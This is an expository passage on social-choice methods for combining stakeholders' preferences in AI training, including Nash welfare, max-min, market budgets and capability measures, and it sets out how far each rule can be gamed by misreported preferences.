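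The method then finds the lottery over complete statements that has the highest Nash welfare. To generate a statement one token at a time, it gives each possible next token a probability equal to that token's share of the lottery among statements that begin with the text so far. The result is in the core, at least relative to the statements in the tree. In a test on a small artificial tree with 81 possible statements, no group could improve on this lottery by using its share of the probability, however extreme people's preferences were. Groups could improve on both a uniform lottery and the statement with the highest total satisfaction, and the gains grew as preferences became more extreme.

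This measure of satisfaction works badly for statements of realistic length, because it multiplies the probabilities of all their tokens. Suppose a person's favourite statement and a decent compromise are each 50 tokens long, and the person's model gives each token a probability of 0.5 in the favourite and 0.4 in the compromise. The favourite then counts as about 70,000 times as satisfying as the compromise. If this is true of everyone, the lottery with the highest Nash welfare gives the compromise no chance and picks among the favourites, much as random dictatorship does.

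The number of possible statements also grows exponentially with length. Blair and Larson suggest choosing several tokens at once to keep the tree small, but prove that this can lose any fraction of the achievable Nash welfare.

When people need one statement instead of a lottery, Blair and Larson return to max-min and search for the statement with the highest probability under the least satisfied person's model. They score each statement by its perplexity, roughly how unlikely a text is under a model, and use the highest value among the people's models. Averaged over three topics, a search that keeps the four most promising beginnings at every step scored 2.87, where lower is better. Picking the best of four ordinary attempts scored 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements and revises them after criticism, scored 9.67.

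However, the search optimised the same quantity that the researchers then measured. When they compared such probabilities with the ratings of 42 people who had written about abortion, they found a positive but fairly weak correlation. Max-min also brings back the old difficulty, because the model of someone who writes in an unusual way may assign a low probability to every proposed statement. The search would then mainly serve that person, even if they would be happy with most of the statements.

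### Sharing out harm

So far each stakeholder has had something to gain, but a developer may also have to decide who is harmed by the system's mistakes. Suppose a model often can't tell whether a medical question is safe to answer. Refusing such questions fails two nurses, while answering them puts a third stakeholder at risk. The developer has to choose what share of these questions to refuse.

Cookson and colleagues show that the theory doesn't carry over from benefits to burdens. The core depends on what a group could do by itself with its share. When people divide chores, a group can do its share without affecting anyone else, but the nurses can't choose a refusal rate that affects only them.

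Lindahl prices don't work well either. Suppose every mistake does 1 unit of harm to each person it affects and none to anyone else. The only Lindahl policy under which all three people suffer some harm refuses two thirds of the doubtful questions, and refusing is the error that hurts the two nurses. With nine nurses, it would refuse 90 per cent. The nurses do worse as their number grows because the Lindahl condition here selects the refusal rate that maximises the *product of the individual harms*.

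Cookson and colleagues propose first converting costs into benefits, where a person's benefit from an outcome is how much better it is for them than their worst outcome. The developer then maximises the Nash welfare of these benefits. Under this rule, which they call Flipped-MNW, the model refuses one third of the doubtful questions when there are two nurses, and 10 per cent when there are nine. The rule satisfies a modified version of the core, in which a group may object only if it would do better by controlling its share of the probability, even assuming that the rest goes to whatever is worst for each of its members.

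The modified core also guarantees that nobody is worse off than if they got their best outcome with probability $1/n$ and their worst one otherwise. This minimal-sounding guarantee conflicts with other reasonable requirements. Suppose there are ten stakeholders and two possible errors. One does 1 unit of harm to the first stakeholder and none to the others. The other does 0.1 units of harm to each of the ten. Many people would say that the fair choice is always to make the second error, which spreads the harm evenly. Cookson and colleagues prove that a rule has to choose it if the rule treats people symmetrically in the simplest cases and doesn't change its choice when unused options are removed. But always making the second error gives the other nine stakeholders their worst outcome every time, which violates the guarantee.

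Yet the second error is the worst outcome for nine of the ten people. The guarantee entitles them to the first error at least 10 per cent of the time. Flipped-MNW makes the first error 90 per cent of the time, which spares nine people a loss of 0.1 each but gives the tenth a loss of 1. The rule gives the same answer whether the tenth person's loss is 1 or 1,000, because it doesn't compare losses between people.

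## How far each criterion can be gamed

Stakeholders gain nothing under Flipped-MNW by exaggerating every loss by the same factor, but they can lie in other ways. They can shrink all their scores, as labeler 1 did in the first example. They can also misstate their preferences, for instance by denying that they like a compromise. If the developer measures what people are able to do, stakeholders can act less able than they are.

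A labeler can game max-min by halving all their scores, but this doesn't work against equal budgets, random dictatorship, Nash welfare or an exact test for envy. Subtracting the same amount from every score can game Nash welfare too. If the developer asked for numbers instead of choices, labeler 2 could subtract 3/8 from both scores, and the policy with the highest Nash welfare would switch from always giving $b$ to always giving $a$. Lies about which options people prefer are even harder to rule out, and most of the theory is about them.

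### What it costs to make lying pointless

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof training method will in some cases achieve only $1/k$ of the total satisfaction that the best policy would. In those cases, average satisfaction falls short of the best by $(k-1)/k$ on a scale from 0 to 1, no matter how much data the method uses.

The proof treats training as an election in which each response is a candidate. Each response has its own feature, so a labeler's weights can express any ranking. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if such a rule doesn't use chance and more than two candidates can win, the same voter always decides the winner.

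Suppose there are ten labelers and the method always picks the first labeler's favorite response. The first labeler values response A at 1 and response B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, for a total value of 1, although B would give 9.99. A method that only chooses between two fixed responses avoids this problem, but it fails completely if everybody wants a third.

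Randomising doesn't remove the limit. Suppose each of the ten labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. Random dictatorship, which picks a labeler at random and uses their favourite, never picks the compromise, so the total is 1 instead of 9.9. The proof assumes that a strategyproof lottery based on one labeler's ranking always picks that labeler's favourite, but it doesn't have to. It could draw a labeler at random and toss a coin between their top two responses. Nobody could gain by lying, and it would pick the compromise half the time. But if each labeler has a thousand favourites that nobody else values, and ranks the compromise just below them, methods of this kind also do badly.

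Random dictatorship guarantees the $1/k$ as long as no score is negative, because each labeler gets their favourite at least one time in $k$. So no strategyproof method can guarantee a higher worst-case total than random dictatorship, the simplest such method.

### Taking the median

A method that maximises the sum can do much worse than $1/k$ when one person lies. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example roughly like this one. Nine labelers care only about accuracy, and the tenth cares only about humour. One response is very accurate. The other contains a trace of humour and many emoji, which nobody cares about. If the tenth labeler claims to love emoji a little more than the other nine together love accuracy, the method picks the second response. The tenth labeler gains very little, and total satisfaction falls to almost nothing.

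One remedy, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, starts with maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs) of how much weight each labeler gives each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature. A labeler whose weight is already above the median can't move the median by exaggerating how much they care. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers every set of weights that fits each labeler's comparisons reasonably well. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians those weights could produce.

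The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the developer can set each feature independently of the others. With exact reports, the best policy then turns every feature with a positive median all the way up and every feature with a negative median all the way down, so only the sign of each median matters. Someone who likes humour can't gain by claiming to dislike it or by exaggerating how much they like it. Halving every weight doesn't change the policy either, because the signs stay the same.

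Real responses involve trade-offs, and in the first example more thoroughness means less warmth, since $a$ has the features (1/2, 1/2) and $b$ has (3/4, 0). Suppose three labelers have weights of (4, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both medians are 1, which favours $a$. The first labeler prefers $b$ and can get it by claiming not to care about warmth, because the median for warmth then drops to 0. The lie raises this labeler's satisfaction from 2.5 to 3. Reporting both weights at a tenth of their true values also works, because the median for warmth then drops to 0.1.

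Even when the assumption holds, a labeler who can only answer comparisons may gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can flip a sign. The possible gain is at most about

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when labeler $i$'s comparisons cover the possible policies badly. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

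Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how much average satisfaction the method loses. One term of the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{d/k}$ as the number of labelers grows. The other is proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$ and shrinks as each labeler answers more questions. The first term depends on the median approaching the average, which doesn't happen in every population. If six in ten labelers give jokes a weight of −0.1 and the other four give them a weight of 1, the average is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the method removes the jokes however many labelers the developer hires. It would also ignore usable Tigrinya, to which most people give a weight of zero.

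### Overstating what one wants to buy

With equal budgets, the best lie is to pretend to want what somebody else wants. In the example with 200 labels, M values legal and medical labels equally, and gets 100 medical labels by telling the truth. If M instead claims that a legal label is worth almost three medical ones, the price of a legal label rises to nearly 1.5 tokens and the price of a medical one falls to about 0.5. L's 100 tokens then buy only 67 legal labels, and M gets the other 33 and all the medical ones. M's score rises from 100 to 133, while L's falls from 300 to 200.

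M can't do better than this by reporting a different fixed value per label, and L can't gain from any lie. Under max-min, M could get nearly all 200 labels by reporting scores close enough to zero.

Economists call a market in which buyers spend fixed budgets a Fisher market. *Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measures how easy such markets are to manipulate by comparing what a buyer can get by lying with what the same buyer gets by being honest. The incentive ratio is the largest multiple of the honest result that a buyer can get by lying, whatever the other buyers report. M's lie gets M 1.33 times as much as honesty would. For linear utilities like M's, the incentive ratio is always below 2, and *Incentive ratios of Fisher markets* shows that it can come arbitrarily close to 2.

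The limit depends on what buyers want. It is about 1.445 when each buyer wants to spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each resource (Cobb–Douglas utilities). In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two buyers have equal budgets. The first wants to spend a quarter of its budget on one good and the rest on the other, and the second wants the reverse. If the first claims to want an even split, it gains 3 per cent and the second loses 9 per cent.

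If buyers need resources in a fixed ratio, the limit is again 2. Dominant resource fairness would be safer in that case because nobody can gain under it by lying about their needs. But there is no limit when a buyer's needs can change abruptly with the amount they have, as with the stakeholder who needs ten medical labels before wanting any legal ones.

There is also no general limit on how much people can gain by gaming a market in which they trade things they already own. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) shows this for markets without budgets, where a trader's income depends on the prices of what they bring. A developer should therefore issue tokens instead of letting stakeholders barter labels they collected themselves.

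These limits apply when one person lies and everyone else is honest. According to *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016), if all buyers with linear utilities lie as well as they can, the outcome still has at least half of the highest possible Nash welfare, measured as a geometric mean. Chen and colleagues expect gains in practice to be far below the limits, because the extreme cases are unusual and a liar needs to know what everyone else wants. For instance, M has to know that L values legal labels at exactly three times medical ones. If M claims a ratio of four instead, M ends up with 67 legal labels and nothing else.

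### No perfect market rule

The developer can't remove M's temptation just by dividing the labels more cleverly. Zhou (1990) proves in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies* that when two people divide two or more goods, any efficient and strategyproof rule gives everything to one of them. This remains true if all utilities are linear. With four or more people, other efficient and strategyproof rules exist, but they may be no more attractive. *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies* leaves open whether every efficient and strategyproof rule always gives everything to one person, though which person may depend on what people report.

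*Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) proves that, even for a single resource, no division rule is efficient, strategyproof and at least as good for everybody as an equal split if people can have any preferences about how much they get.

More stakeholders make lying much less profitable. Suppose there are ten stakeholders like L, ten like M and ten times as many labels. If one M lies, the honest Ms stop buying legal labels once those labels cost more than medical ones, so the liar can't raise the price much except at its own expense. The best lie gains about 1.3 per cent, instead of 33 per cent.

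Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn this into a criterion. A rule meets it if honesty is best for anybody who treats prices as fixed, so that in a large enough market nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by lying. They average the gain over a probability distribution of other people's reports, since a liar rarely knows exactly what the others will do. Market equilibrium has long been known to have this property. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* traces the idea to a 1976 analysis by Roberts and Postlewaite.

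Halving one's scores under max-min doesn't become unprofitable in the same way, because the rule maximises the lowest score however many people there are. But the market is still open to collusion. If all ten Ms agree to tell the same lie, each gains 33 per cent again. Stakeholders in AI training are often organised groups, such as professions or language communities, so a developer shouldn't count them as thousands of independent buyers.

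### Letting others pay for the compromise

People can't take private shares of a shared policy, but they can free-ride on others who support the options they like. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) gives a simple example, which we can apply to the format of a chatbot's answers. One person likes lists and short paragraphs, a second likes only short paragraphs, and a third likes only essays. The developer decides how often to use each format, and a person's satisfaction is how often they get a format they like.

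Max-min uses short paragraphs half the time and essays half the time, so everyone is satisfied half the time. If the first person denies liking short paragraphs, the rule uses each of the three formats a third of the time. The first person is then satisfied two thirds of the time, while the others drop to one third. This is free-riding, because the first person still enjoys the short paragraphs but leaves the second person to ask for them.

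The lie would fail if the developer could stop the first person from getting short paragraphs, because that person would then enjoy only the lists. Aziz and colleagues prove that under max-min, nobody can gain by lying if people never receive what they claim to dislike. A club can meet this condition by turning people away from meetings they said they couldn't attend, but a developer would have to give people separate outputs.

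If the rule maximises Nash welfare, the first person gains nothing by lying in this example, because the rule already satisfies them two thirds of the time by using short paragraphs. Maximising Nash welfare isn't strategyproof in general, though. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) proves that with at least six people and four options, no rule is efficient, strategyproof and certain to give everybody something they like at least some of the time.

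A rule can have any two of the three properties. Always picking the most popular option is efficient and strategyproof, but minorities may get nothing. Nash welfare is efficient and gives everybody something, but people can gain by lying. A variant of random dictatorship is strategyproof and gives everybody something. Under it, each person's share goes to the option with the most supporters among those they like. This finds many compromises, but not all of them. Aziz and colleagues construct a case in which the resulting loss in satisfaction grows with the population. With 1,000 people, another policy would make everybody more than three times as satisfied.

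### How much a free rider can gain

Suppose there are four options and four people. Eva likes X, Y and Z, Femi likes only X, Gil likes W and Y, and Hana likes W and Z. The policy with the highest Nash welfare uses W and X half the time each, so all four people are satisfied half the time. If Eva denies liking X, the policy selected instead uses each option a quarter of the time, which satisfies her three quarters of the time.

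| | Honest | Nash welfare after Eva's lie | Max-min after Eva's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Femi | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Gil | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Hana | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Under Nash welfare, Femi pays for the whole of Eva's gain. Max-min spreads the loss more evenly, but Eva gains more.

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) proves that under Nash welfare a person can at most double their satisfaction by lying, while under max-min the possible gain grows in proportion to the number of options. The same limit for Nash welfare holds when people report strengths of preference, as long as each person's satisfaction with a mix of two policies is at least the average of their satisfaction with each. Under Nash welfare, no group can lie to more than double every member's satisfaction.

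The proof uses two facts. First, when everyone reports honestly, dividing each person's satisfaction under any other policy by their satisfaction under the chosen one gives ratios that add up to at most $n$, as in the argument about harm ratios. Second, one person's report can reduce the product of everyone else's satisfaction by at most a factor of $e$ (about 2.72), compared with leaving that person out. If a lie more than doubled the liar's satisfaction, the product for the others would have to fall by more than that factor.

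The same reasoning applies to labels, since any division of them is an average of all-or-nothing divisions. So if a developer maximises Nash welfare directly, without using prices, the limit of 2 holds again, even for the stakeholder who needs ten medical labels first. However, the resulting division may no longer be envy-free.

Every power mean with an exponent below 1 has an incentive ratio of at least 2. This is true even at 0.999, although the plain average (exponent 1) is strategyproof when people can only like or dislike each option. In simulations, people could gain by lying in almost every case under both Nash welfare and max-min, but the gains under Nash welfare were always small.

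### Pretending to envy

Nobody needs to lie to get their favourite output when outputs aren't scarce, but people can pretend to envy each other when outputs are costly. Ben, for example, got the large model 20 per cent of the time so that he wouldn't envy Ana's medium one. He values the small, medium and large models at 0.5, 0.6 and 1. If he claims the medium model is worth 0.7 to him, the developer has to give him the large model 40 per cent of the time. This raises his true satisfaction from 0.6 to 0.7 and costs 4.6 cents per answer, less than the 5 cents for the medium model.

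He has to be careful, because above about 0.72 the medium model becomes the cheaper way to satisfy him. The developer then gives him that model, and he is back to 0.6.

A better rule can't always prevent such lies. Suppose two people are dividing something whose parts differ, such as an expert's working day. For each person, some point splits the day into two parts they like equally. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) shows that if the possible preferences include at least three different such points, no rule can be envy-free, efficient and strategyproof all at once.

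### Acting helpless

A developer who trains for what people are able to do doesn't use their satisfaction scores, so people can't affect the training by shrinking their scores or misstating their preferences. But the developer has to observe what people can do, and people can fail on purpose.

Suppose the developer uses Heitzig and Potham's measure with $\xi=1$ and $\zeta=2$, and can raise one person's chance of attaining each of four goals by 25 percentage points. Helping the Tigrinya speaker raises her effective number of goals from 1.25 to 2, which lowers the sum inside the aggregate by 0.30. The fussy user can already attain everything, so helping him doesn't change the sum. But if he pretends to attain each of the four goals only one time in five, helping him seems to lower the sum by 0.31, so the developer helps him instead of her.

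If he pretends to be completely helpless, helping him seems to lower the sum by only 0.20, so the help goes to her. Turning a hopeless case into a nearly hopeless one counts for little under this measure, so the best lie is to appear to be struggling but able to benefit from help.

A user can understate his capabilities but not overstate them, because someone who can't read a lease can't pretend to understand it. Understating them is easy only if the developer uses a separate test. If the developer observes everyday life instead, the fussy user has to leave real fines unappealed to keep up the act. He also gains only if the extra help is of some use to him. An organisation like L, which competes for legal labels, has a stronger motive. To game London and Heidari's approach, a person would only need to appear to be below one of the minimum levels.

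The same problem affects the insurance that goes with equal budgets. In the earlier example, stakeholders whose labels were a quarter as effective as usual received 190 labels instead of 95. A stakeholder could label badly on purpose while the developer measures effectiveness, receive the extra labels, and then label properly with twice as many labels as everyone else. Cheating is harder if the developer measures effectiveness for a whole language at once, because its speakers would have to cheat together.

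People can also try to influence the list of goals. Suppose tenants' groups persuade the developer to split "understanding a lease" into four goals, for the rent, the deposit, repairs and notice periods. Before the split, making the lease understandable and making a medicine leaflet understandable would each raise the Tigrinya speaker's effective number of goals from 1.25 to about 2.2. After the split, the lease would raise the number from 1.4 to 5.2, and the leaflet would raise it only to 2.4. The lease now comes first, although nobody has lied and nobody's abilities have changed. A pharmacists' association could respond by asking the developer to split the leaflet goal too.

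### Whether people do this

People adapt their feedback when they know how a system uses it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a music player the researchers had built. In the first session, participants behaved as they normally would. Before the second, they read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. Those told it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told it relied mainly on listening time.

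Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half knew only that the researchers wanted to learn about people's tastes in music. Those who expected recommendations behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests that they were trying to get better recommendations. The differences weren't limited to very active users, and older participants adapted their behaviour too, though they might be expected to be less aware of algorithms.

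In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did such things on real platforms. Some keep several accounts for different moods, and some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar recommendations. This is the same tactic as denying that one likes a compromise, but here the aim is to help the algorithm serve the user better.

The experiment can't show whether people would lie at other people's expense, since participants weren't competing for anything. Pressing "like" more often may also be a way to express true preferences more clearly. But a short description changed how people gave feedback, so a developer that publishes its rule for combining feedback should expect some labelers to adjust their feedback to it. An organised group with a stake in the outcome would presumably try harder than participants who were only choosing songs.

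The table shows what a single stakeholder can gain from each kind of lie, except where it mentions a group.

| Criterion | Shrinking all scores | Misstating preferences | Acting less able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min on satisfaction scores | Can gain almost everything | Gain can grow with the number of options | Helps only if it lowers the scores |
| Median of labelers' weights | No gain with exact reports and independent features | No gain with exact reports and independent features | No effect |
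| Equal budgets in a market | No effect | Less than double for linear utilities, and little in a large market | Can raise insurance payments |
| Random dictatorship | No effect | No gain | No effect |
| Policy proportional to worst win rates | Noisier choices lose influence | A group with share $w$ gets its favourite at most $(w+1)/2$ of the time | No effect |
| Highest Nash welfare, shared policy | Halving has no effect, subtracting can at most double satisfaction | At most double | No effect |
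| Freedom from envy | No effect, unless the test allows a tolerance | Can gain when outputs are costly | No direct effect |
| What people are able to do | No effect | No effect, unless a survey sets the goals | Can attract more help |

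## What each criterion can no longer express

Criteria under which a person gains nothing by halving all their scores also ignore the size of honest scores, so they can't account for someone who really does care ten times as much as everyone else.

Suppose a chatbot designs web pages, and the developer has to decide whether the default design flashes. One user slightly prefers flashing pages, while flashing gives another user seizures. Random dictatorship, which lets a randomly drawn stakeholder decide, makes half the pages flash. Maximising Nash welfare does the same if we measure each person's satisfaction relative to their worst option. Maximising the sum of honest satisfaction scores would make none of them flash.

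Scores can also show how well off people are to begin with. If an hour of an expert's time would raise one person's score from 2 to 3 and another's from 8 to 9, max-min gives the hour to the first person, whereas equal budgets give each of them half.

| Criterion | What it uses | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of satisfaction scores | How much each change matters to each person, on a common scale | How well off people are to begin with |
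| Max-min on satisfaction scores | How well off people are, on a common scale | How much better-off people lose |
| Highest Nash welfare | Each person's scores, measured from a zero point | Whose scores are larger overall |
| Equal budgets in a market | How each person ranks bundles of resources | Strength of preference between people, and how well off they are |
| Random dictatorship | Each person's favourite | Everything below the favourite |
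| Freedom from envy | Whether anyone prefers another person's bundle | By how much, and how well off anyone is |
| What people are able to do | People's abilities | Their preferences, unless a survey sets the goals |

In *Fair Allocation Rules*, Thomson (2007) surveys rules that use only people's rankings, but concedes that judgements about distribution often compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Satisfaction scores also leave things out, because a single number can't represent someone who is unable to weigh two values, such as honesty and kindness, against each other, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

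### Rejecting what everybody prefers

A rule is welfarist if its ranking of outcomes depends only on how well off each person is by their own judgment. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, prove that any other continuous rule, including one that ignores satisfaction, will sometimes rank an outcome above one that everybody prefers to it.

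The proof takes only a few steps. Let $F(x)$ be the number that the rule gives to outcome $x$, and let $u_i(x)$ be person $i$'s utility. If $F$ depends on something besides utilities, there must be two outcomes $x$ and $y$ with

$$u_i(x) = u_i(y) \text{ for everyone, but } F(x) > F(y).$$

Let $y_\epsilon$ be $y$ with everybody given a small extra amount $\epsilon$ of something they all like, such as money. Because $F$ is continuous, $F(x) > F(y_\epsilon)$ still holds when $\epsilon$ is small enough. But everybody was indifferent between $x$ and $y$, so everybody prefers $y_\epsilon$ to $x$.

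Suppose one policy explains leases properly, another explains them badly but is funnier, and every user likes the two equally. A developer who measures what people are able to do would choose the first. If the funnier policy also gave each user one cent of credit, every user would prefer it, but the developer would still choose the first.

A rule can avoid this if abilities matter only when everybody is exactly indifferent, but that is so rare that abilities would hardly ever affect the decision. Equal budgets also avoid the problem, because under ideal conditions the market produces an efficient division without ranking the other divisions.

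Kaplow and Shavell regard the theorem as a reason to reject the capability approach. A supporter of that approach can reply that unanimous preferences aren't always good evidence of what people need. If the users prefer the funnier policy only because no software has ever explained a lease to them properly, they are like the contented Tigrinya speaker, and Sen argued that we shouldn't defer to such preferences. Still, the developer would have to defend the decision to users who all preferred the other policy.

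### Using rankings of things nobody receives

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) replied that the theorem covers less than the article's title suggests. It applies to a group of people whose preferences are fixed, and it requires a rule to treat two outcomes as equally good if everybody in the group is indifferent between them. The rule can still use people's rankings of resources instead of satisfaction scores to decide who is worse off, as long as a person counts as better off whenever they get something they prefer.

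Such a rule has to break the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous. It requires that the ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, Fleurbaey (2006) proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem for measures of how well off people are, showing that no such measure can respect each person's own preferences, use only rankings, and ignore how people rank things they don't have.

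A developer therefore has to give up one of these requirements. Giving up respect for people's own preferences allows a common standard, such as a list of capabilities, and giving up the restriction to rankings allows satisfaction scores. Fleurbaey prefers to give up independence, because how people rank things they don't have can be good evidence of how fairly they are treated.

The earlier example with 100 legal and 100 medical labels illustrates this. L values a legal label at 3 and a medical one at 1, while M values both at 1. Max-min on satisfaction scores gave L 50 legal labels and M the rest. L would rather have had half of each kind, but M prefers what it got. This suggests that max-min treats L worse than M, and we don't need to compare their scores to see it. But this argument depends on how they rank an equal split that nobody has proposed, so independence rules it out.

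Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but replied that the point was irrelevant to their purpose, because they were targeting principles like "the punishment should fit the crime", which give weight to something other than utilities even within one society. They also find independence compelling and expect most philosophers to accept it. For a developer, this means that the theorem applies to a measure of abilities that ignores what people want, but a measure based on people's own rankings of resources can avoid it.

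### Why freedom turns into counting

A developer who measures abilities without using preferences needs another way to compare two people's options. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that counting the options is the only way that satisfies three plausible axioms.

One axiom is that all single-option menus offer the same freedom, namely none. Another is that a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. The last is that adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which offers more freedom.

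The single options $a$ and $c$ tie, so adding $b$ to both means that the menus $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ tie. Options $b$ and $d$ also tie, so adding $c$ to both means that $\{b,c\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ tie. Therefore $\{a,b\}$ ties with $\{c,d\}$. The same argument works for larger menus of equal size. Two options beat one, so adding another option to both menus shows that three beat two, and so on.

By this measure, a user who can have answers in English in any of three fonts is freer than one who can choose between English and Tigrinya. This result comes mostly from the axiom about adding options. A menu with only English in Arial ties with a menu with only Tigrinya in Arial. Adding English in Times to both gives the first user a near-duplicate and the second a real choice, but the axiom requires the two menus to tie again.

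When a person can attain every goal with certainty, Heitzig and Potham's measure of power also amounts to counting. The theorem suggests that no formula that keeps the three axioms will fix this. Other theorists have proposed measuring how different the options are, or counting only the essential ones. Somebody then has to decide which differences matter or which options are essential, and that is hard without considering what people want.

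### Having more of everything and being worse off

Abilities also come in several kinds, so a developer who wants to help the worst-off has to combine them into one index. The developer can postpone this by setting a minimum level for each ability, but only while everybody can reach every minimum.

If the index uses the same weights for everybody, it will sometimes conflict with what people prefer. Sen suggested the more cautious approach of comparing two people only when every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer. Somebody with more of *every* ability would then count as better off, and many other comparisons would stay open. Brun and Tungodden (1998), in *The indexing impasse*, prove that even this approach conflicts with respecting everybody's preferences, unless those preferences are all the same.

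Suppose we measure how many kinds of legal and medical question each person can get properly answered. Ines would give up three kinds of medical question for one kind of legal question, and Jonas would do the reverse. We can then argue as follows:

- Ines is better off with 12 legal and 6 medical than with 7 legal and 13 medical, because she prefers it.
- Ines with 7 legal and 13 medical is better off than Jonas with 6 legal and 12 medical, because she has more of both.
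- Jonas is better off with 6 legal and 12 medical than with 13 legal and 7 medical, because he prefers it.
- Jonas with 13 legal and 7 medical is better off than Ines with 12 legal and 6 medical, because he has more of both.

Put together, these comparisons make Ines better off than herself. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, give a general proof of this kind and conclude that we should reject the comparisons based on having more of everything. In their example, one person cares almost only about apples and has 100 oranges and 1 apple. Another cares almost only about oranges and has 99 oranges and no apples. The first has more of both fruits, but it's hard to believe they are better off.

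Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, prove that unanimous preferences also conflict with a principle of redistribution that seems obviously fair. The principle is to move some resources from a person who has more of everything to one who has less, as long as this doesn't reverse their positions. The example of Ines and Jonas shows this conflict. The last two columns of the table give each person's own valuation, which counts 3 for each kind of question they care about more and 1 for the other.

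| Division | Ines has | Jonas has | Ines's value | Jonas's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 legal, 3 medical | 14 legal, 10 medical | 36 | 44 |
| B, after a transfer from Jonas in A | 12 legal, 6 medical | 13 legal, 7 medical | 42 | 34 |
| C | 10 legal, 14 medical | 3 legal, 11 medical | 44 | 36 |
| D, after a transfer from Ines in C | 7 legal, 13 medical | 6 legal, 12 medical | 34 | 42 |

The principle ranks B above A and D above C. But both people prefer A to D and C to B. So B ranks above A, A above D, D above C, and C above B, which leaves no best division. With only two people, this cycle requires the totals to differ, as they might if the developer were also choosing what to train the model on. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that with three or more people, a cycle can occur even when the totals are fixed.

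Fleurbaey's proof extends from these bundles of abilities to capability sets, which are sets of options to choose from. He accepts that a badly composed set does less harm than a badly composed bundle, because the person can still choose from it, but he sees no reason to deny people a say in what their sets contain.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy still allow comparisons based on having more of everything when nobody has reliable information about preferences, or when it would be wrong to use that information. Their example is a black market in kidneys, which shows what poor people would accept for a kidney, though perhaps that information shouldn't influence policy. A developer might say the same about preferences formed by years of using bad software.

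### What a test for envy can't rank

A test for envy doesn't need an index, but it gives only a pass or a fail. As Heath objected, it can't rank the outcomes that fail.

An outcome can also pass the envy-freeness test while wasting resources. Throwing away all 200 labels would pass, and so would giving L and M 50 legal and 50 medical labels each. But if L then traded its medical labels for M's legal ones, L's labels would be worth 300 to it instead of 200, and M would be no worse off.

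The test also doesn't account for urgent need. Suppose two users have run out of messages for the day, and the developer can give out one more. One user wants a limerick, and the other wants to know whether the pills her child has swallowed are dangerous. Whoever gets the message, the other user will envy them, so the developer can pass the test only by withholding the message or giving both users an equal chance of getting it.

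Ranking every outcome that passes the test above every outcome that fails it would again mean rejecting changes that everybody wants. If two stakeholders have 10 labels each and the developer finds another 101, giving 1 to one stakeholder and 100 to the other benefits both but creates envy. One could instead follow unanimous preferences first and use the test only when people disagree. Fleurbaey and Trannoy cite a proof by Koichi Tadenuma that such a ranking can contain a cycle, as the ranking of A, B, C and D did.

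### Shares of a common bundle

Egalitarian equivalence, which Pazner and Schmeidler (1978) introduced in *Egalitarian equivalent allocations*, offers a compromise. The developer picks a reference bundle $r$ and asks what share of it each person would find exactly as good as what they have. If person $i$ has $x_i$, this share is the number $\lambda_i$ for which

$$u_i(\lambda_i\, r) = u_i(x_i).$$

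A division is egalitarian-equivalent if everyone's share is the same. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet later developed rankings of all possible divisions from ideas like this one. A simple version applies max-min to the shares, so the best division is the one whose lowest $\lambda_i$ is highest.

Take all 200 labels as the reference bundle. They are worth 400 to L and 200 to M. If L gets $x$ legal labels and M gets everything else, the shares are equal when

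$$\frac{3x}{400} = \frac{200-x}{200},$$

which gives $x = 80$. L finds its 80 legal labels as good as 60 per cent of everything, and M thinks the same of its 20 legal and 100 medical labels. Neither envies the other.

If M halves every score, its share stays at 60 per cent, because the same two bundles still score equally. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the share either, so the developer doesn't need a common scale or a zero point. M can still gain by misreporting its preferences. If it reports that a legal label is worth almost three medical ones, it gets about 133 labels instead of 120.

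The result depends heavily on the reference bundle:

| Reference bundle | L receives | M receives | Share for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 legal and 100 medical | 80 legal | 20 legal, 100 medical | 60% |
| 100 legal | 100 legal | 100 medical | 100% |
| 100 medical | 50 legal | 50 legal, 100 medical | 150% |

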